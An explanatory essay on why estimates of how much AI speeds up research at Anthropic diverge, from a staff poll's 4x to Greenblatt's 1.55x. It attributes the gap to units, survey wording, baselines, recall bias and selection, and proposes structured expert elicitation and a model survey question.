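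The condition also concerns how quickly the multiplier grows with each better model, so a company could fall well short of it and still progress twice as fast as it would without AI. Replacing the 4x with the 12x from the autumn polls would give 15.5% per point, just over the threshold, if the models behind the two figures had the same score. But Anthropic's newer internal models score higher, which brings the percentage back down.

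## Why the answers differ so much

In the spring of 2026, four numbers circulated for how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The staff poll gave 4x. Greenblatt guessed 1.55x for serial labor acceleration, which his formula converts to about 1.27x for software progress and about 1.18x for overall progress. Greenblatt's three numbers express the same opinion about AI's usefulness but measure different things. Only the gap between 4x and 1.55x can reflect a real disagreement about how useful AI is, and part of that gap may also come from wording.

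### One opinion in three units

The table takes the poll answer literally, as a serial labor acceleration, and converts it in the same way as Greenblatt's.

| Quantity | Poll answer | Greenblatt's judgment | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | 4x | 1.55x | 2.6 |
| Software progress | 2.15x | 1.27x | 1.7 |
| Overall progress | 1.75x | 1.18x | 1.5 |

One person's estimate of "4x" and another's of "1.18x" differ by a factor of about 3.4. When both are expressed as overall progress, they differ by a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the apparent disagreement came from the difference in units.

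The conversion relies on uncertain assumptions, but they matter less than the starting labor figure. With a labor exponent of 0.3 to 0.7 and software accounting for 50% to 80% of progress, the poll's 1.55x labor gives an overall speedup of 1.07x to 1.29x. Greenblatt's 4x labor gives 1.26x even under the least favorable of these assumptions. Changing the assumptions therefore barely brings his answer into the poll's range. To move it further into that range, he would have to lower his estimate of how much Anthropic's staff gain from AI.

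### The wording behind the 4x

When Greenblatt wrote his criticism, outsiders knew very little about the question Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives more detail. In March, the company polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The system card had given a geometric mean of about the same size. A few very high answers can't have produced that figure, because the median implies that about half of the respondents said roughly 4x or more.

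The phrase about projects suggests that the question measures uplift on old tasks. By METR's ordering, that is the smallest of the three measures, so the gain in value should be at least as large. If the staff followed the wording and judged accurately, the value of their work rose at least fourfold. In that case, low-value tasks can't explain the gap between Greenblatt's estimate and the staff's, and they simply disagree.

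But "kinds of projects" is a loose limit. METR found a similar problem in an estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. The estimate assumed that 11% of work, weighted by wages, is in categories where people regularly use Claude, and that Claude makes this work five times as fast. METR objected that people bring Claude the jobs within each category that suit it best. A translator might get a fivefold speedup on the paragraphs that suit Claude and little on the rest. If people shift enough of their work toward such jobs, METR argued, even a huge speedup on the observed tasks is consistent with a tiny gain in value. An Anthropic researcher who runs the same kind of project as before but adds ten extra charts and a second analysis could also answer 4x in good faith.

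The wording could therefore explain anything from none of the gap to all of it. If the staff were describing the speed of their current tasks, applying the relationship between speed and value in METR's survey reduces their 4x estimate to between 1.5x and 2.4x. That closes at least half of the gap with Greenblatt on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be "somewhat lower" than 4x, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It still found the overall claim plausible but gave no corrected number.

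### Baselines and dates

The choice of baseline year makes little difference as long as it comes before coding agents. Anthropic's staff remembered a gain of only 1.2x in August 2024, so including the AI of that date in the baseline would lower a 4x answer to about 3.3x. The difference between using a 2020 baseline and a 2022 one should be smaller than that. Lifland preferred a recent baseline because people can picture it more easily. The reader who challenged him expected most visitors to AI 2027 to assume that the baseline was no AI at all.

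The choice of baseline matters more when the baseline is a time when agents were already useful. The 4x would be about 2.7x if measured against the tools of August 2025, when staff reported 1.5x. A respondent who compares a new model with the previous one would give an even smaller number. Greenblatt put the labor acceleration from Claude Opus 4.5 at about 1.3x, so by his estimate Mythos Preview added about 1.2x to that.

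The date of an estimate matters more. If the gain above 1x doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding, an engineer who correctly says 2x today should say 2.5x in three months and about 6.3x in a year. Two surveys three months apart can therefore differ by 25% even if everyone involved agrees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described similar growth in a February 2026 podcast interview, guessing that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

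### One person's speedup and a company's

Amodei and his staff may also have been estimating different things. In the same month as his guess, 16 staff members estimated their own speedup, with a median of 2x. Greenblatt's formula converts a 2x labor speedup into about 1.3x overall progress, so if Amodei meant overall progress, the difference in units explains roughly four fifths of the gap between his guess and their median.

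The formula includes only one constraint on a company's speed, compute. In a discussion of Greenblatt's post, one commenter argued that averaging individual speedups can't give an organization's speedup. If AI widens the tightest bottleneck fourfold, the company moves only as fast as the next tightest one allows. Anthropic ran into this problem when its staff produced more code and human review became a new bottleneck. Its employees also now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

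Another commenter replied that few stages of research are bottlenecks in this strict sense, because a company can do more of the work that AI speeds up and less of the rest. Greenblatt agreed that bottlenecks exist but doubted that they were the main reason for a labor acceleration far below 4x. He may be right, but a poll of individuals can't test this. METR (2026) considers inferring the speed of AI progress from individual answers a deeper problem than choosing which average to use.

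Estimates also vary with how much compute respondents need for their work. A 1.55x labor speedup can produce 1.55x progress for someone whose work requires no training runs, but only about 1.27x at a frontier company. This is one reason Lifland expects people outside the labs to report larger speedups. Expertise probably matters too, because AI helps people less when they already know a large codebase well, but nobody has isolated this effect among lab researchers.

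### The tasks people remember

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested one reason for the high poll answers. People who have just received a much better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and that the model now does quickly. They have not yet noticed that the tasks it doesn't speed up now take up most of their time.

The engineer from the earlier example shows how large the bias might be. Her AI makes her four times as fast at code but no faster at design. In her first days with the tool, she thinks only of coding and says 4x. If she remembers design but takes a simple average of the two speedups, she says 2.5x. Her week is worth only twice as much as before, so thinking only of her best tasks has doubled her answer. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold error would account for almost three quarters of the gap between 4x and 1.55x.

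The timing of the poll fits this explanation, because staff answered in March after only a few weeks with Mythos Preview. Anthropic could check by asking the same people again several months later about the same model and the same month of work. If the median fell a lot, much of the original 4x was enthusiasm.

The second problem with remembered tasks is that people do some of them only because AI made them quick. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A survey about speed would count all four years, although nobody would have assigned a person to the job for that long. Kwa argues that we can still estimate a minimum value for low-value code from people's choices. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a minor task and she chooses it over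 writing core code by hand, then the amount of it she could do in an hour by hand must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of core work. On that reasoning, the fixes were worth at least as much as what the engineer could have done by hand in the time spent supervising them, but less than four years of ordinary work.

### Who answers and what they stand to gain

Part of the difference between the staff polls and the trial results comes from who took part. Polls come out too high because enthusiasts are more likely to answer a survey about AI, while METR found that its trial was losing enthusiasts, which makes trial results too low.

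Anthropic surveyed heavy users in November 2025 and a broader group in February 2026. The mean estimate was about a fifth lower in the second survey, despite a newer model, but the median was the same. Surveying heavy users can therefore inflate the mean, but there is no sign that it explains a median of 4x.

The effect of company loyalty is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the form for its 2025 staff survey, begins by asking for the respondent's name, team and number of direct reports. Employees who wanted to make a good impression therefore knew their names would be attached to their ratings of their employer's product. The form then asks how much of their work involved AI 12 months earlier. The answers are in bands of 20 percentage points, so an average calculated from them can be off by up to ten points. Asking about the past first may also lead people to think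 in terms of growth.

The available evidence suggests loyalty has a modest effect. In February 2026, the median gain that Anthropic's staff reported was within the range that outsiders gave in METR's survey, although most of the outsiders had no AI product to defend. OpenAI's researchers have much the same incentives as Anthropic's, but their answers implied a gain far smaller than 4x. Loyalty can also lower estimates, because a high estimate brings a company closer to the point where its own safety policy requires more precautions.

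Deference among forecasters makes the spread look smaller than it should. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. Suppose the correlation among Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland is 0.8, which is plausible for people who share models and private estimates. Three forecasters are then worth about 1.15 independent ones. Their low estimates of overall progress deserve attention because of the reasoning behind them, but the number of forecasters who agree adds little.

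### What structured elicitation could fix

Other fields also ask experts for numbers when they can't measure a quantity. Formal procedures for obtaining and combining these judgments are called expert elicitation. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that people rely on it when other data don't exist, which also makes the answers hard to check. Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare five protocols for healthcare decisions. Two of the protocols address problems that have come up in the AI surveys.

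Cooke's "classical model" tests experts by asking them, alongside the real questions, calibration questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 90% of the true answers will fall between her first and third values. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

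For example, suppose there are ten calibration questions. For one expert, one true value falls below her range, four fall in the lower half and five in the upper half. Her score is about 0.68. For a second expert, five true values fall below his range, two in the lower half, two in the upper half and one above the range. His score is about 0.0005. The classical model multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and weights each expert by the result. The second expert would have almost no influence on the combined answer.

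An AI company could test its staff's calibration by asking how many hours their last five tasks took, what share of their merged code an agent wrote, or how many runs launched by agents failed last month. It could also time a few randomly chosen tasks done without AI and ask people to predict the times. These questions would show who tends to overrate AI, but they wouldn't test the separate skill of imagining a whole company without it.

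Weighting also helps only if some of the experts are accurate. The developers in METR's early trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so there may have been few good judges among them to weight more heavily. METR knows of no other study that has collected both beliefs and measurements of the same quantity from the same people, so nobody can say yet whether AI company staff would be more accurate.

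The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) addresses misunderstanding and deference. Experts first give private estimates. A facilitator then shows them one another's estimates and leads a discussion of the reasons. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these by a mathematical rule, so the group doesn't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues, who work in ecology, describe how to add performance weights from the classical model to this procedure.

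If Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt wrote down their estimates and reasons before seeing anyone else's, readers could tell how much independent opinion lay behind the final numbers. Discussing the estimates afterward would catch confusions like the one between labor and progress on the AI 2027 form. The IDEA protocol would also have required the skeptics in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey to explain their answers, not just the five people the company contacted.

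Careful survey design could remove most of the confusion about which quantity, unit, baseline and date an estimate refers to, and reduce the effects of faulty recall and deference. An outside organization could collect the answers and withhold respondents' names from their employer, which would weaken any incentive to please it. Selection bias would remain a problem unless companies chose respondents at random and most of them replied.

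No procedure will make well-informed people agree about a hypothetical company, and combining their answers can hide the disagreement. The geometric mean of 1.55x and 4x is about 2.5x, which both sides might find implausible. The classical model instead averages the experts' probability distributions. If both camps are confident, the result has peaks near 1.55x and 4x, so readers can see the disagreement.

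### A model question

The following question uses serial labor acceleration because staff can judge how much AI helps people work more accurately than they can judge how progress depends on compute. Analysts can convert the answers into estimates of overall progress afterwards.

> Consider all the work that [company] did on its AI models in March. First list the activities that took most of your team's time that month, including those AI didn't help with, and estimate how much AI sped up each one. Now imagine that nobody at the company could use any AI tool from after 2020 to do their own work that month, and that everyone had already had six months to adapt. The company has the same staff and computing power, and it can still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data or grade answers. To make up for the lost tools, everyone works X times as fast at everything, including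 thinking and meetings, without getting tired. For what X would the company's research have advanced as far as it really did, even if people had to do different work to get there? Give the lowest plausible X, the highest plausible X, your best estimate, and the probability that the true X lies in that range.

| Clause | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| All the work the company did | People otherwise answer for themselves, and individual gains don't add up to the company's. |
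| March 1 to March 31 | A finished month stops people from rating a model they received yesterday, and lets analysts compare answers from different companies. |
| List the activities first | Respondents have to remember the tasks that AI didn't speed up before they choose a number. |
| No AI tool from after 2020 | The baseline stays the same in every later survey, and excludes AI that was useful for research. |
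| Six months to adapt | The answer should leave out the temporary disruption of losing familiar tools. |
| Same staff and computing power | Otherwise people may credit AI with the effects of hiring or new chips. |
| Models can still generate data and grade answers | Some training methods need AI to work at all, and removing it would make X enormous for reasons unrelated to staff. |
| X times as fast at everything | This separates serial from parallel labor acceleration, and a speedup of coding from a speedup of the whole job. |
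| Advanced as far, even by different work | Extra dashboards don't count unless they helped the research. |
| Lowest, highest, best estimate and probability | A range shows whether two people really disagree, and is the kind of answer that calibration questions can test. |

The clause about different work addresses an objection from a reader of Greenblatt's post at Redwood Research. AI's advantage over people at coding is so large that even very fast people without AI would write less code than ordinary people with it, and would spend more of their time on other things. A question about reproducing the same work would therefore give too high an answer, while one about equal progress allows for this change in how people spend their time.

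The question is long, and the 2020 baseline is hard to picture for staff who have never worked without AI. METR's respondents struggled even with simpler questions about value. A company should therefore try the question on a few people first and have them explain their reasoning aloud. Another reader of the Redwood Research post suggested that Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project write the survey for the labs, since company leaders may not know what to ask or have time to think about it. The reader recalled that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had named better data on internal acceleration as a priority for the year.

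Anthropic could also test how much of the gap comes from wording. It could randomly give half of its staff the March wording and the other half the model question, with both groups answering about the same month and the same tools. If the second group's median was near 1.5x while the first group's stayed near 4x, most of the dispute with Greenblatt came from the wording. If both medians were near 4x, the staff would disagree with him about how much AI helps them, and the next step would be to try calibration questions.
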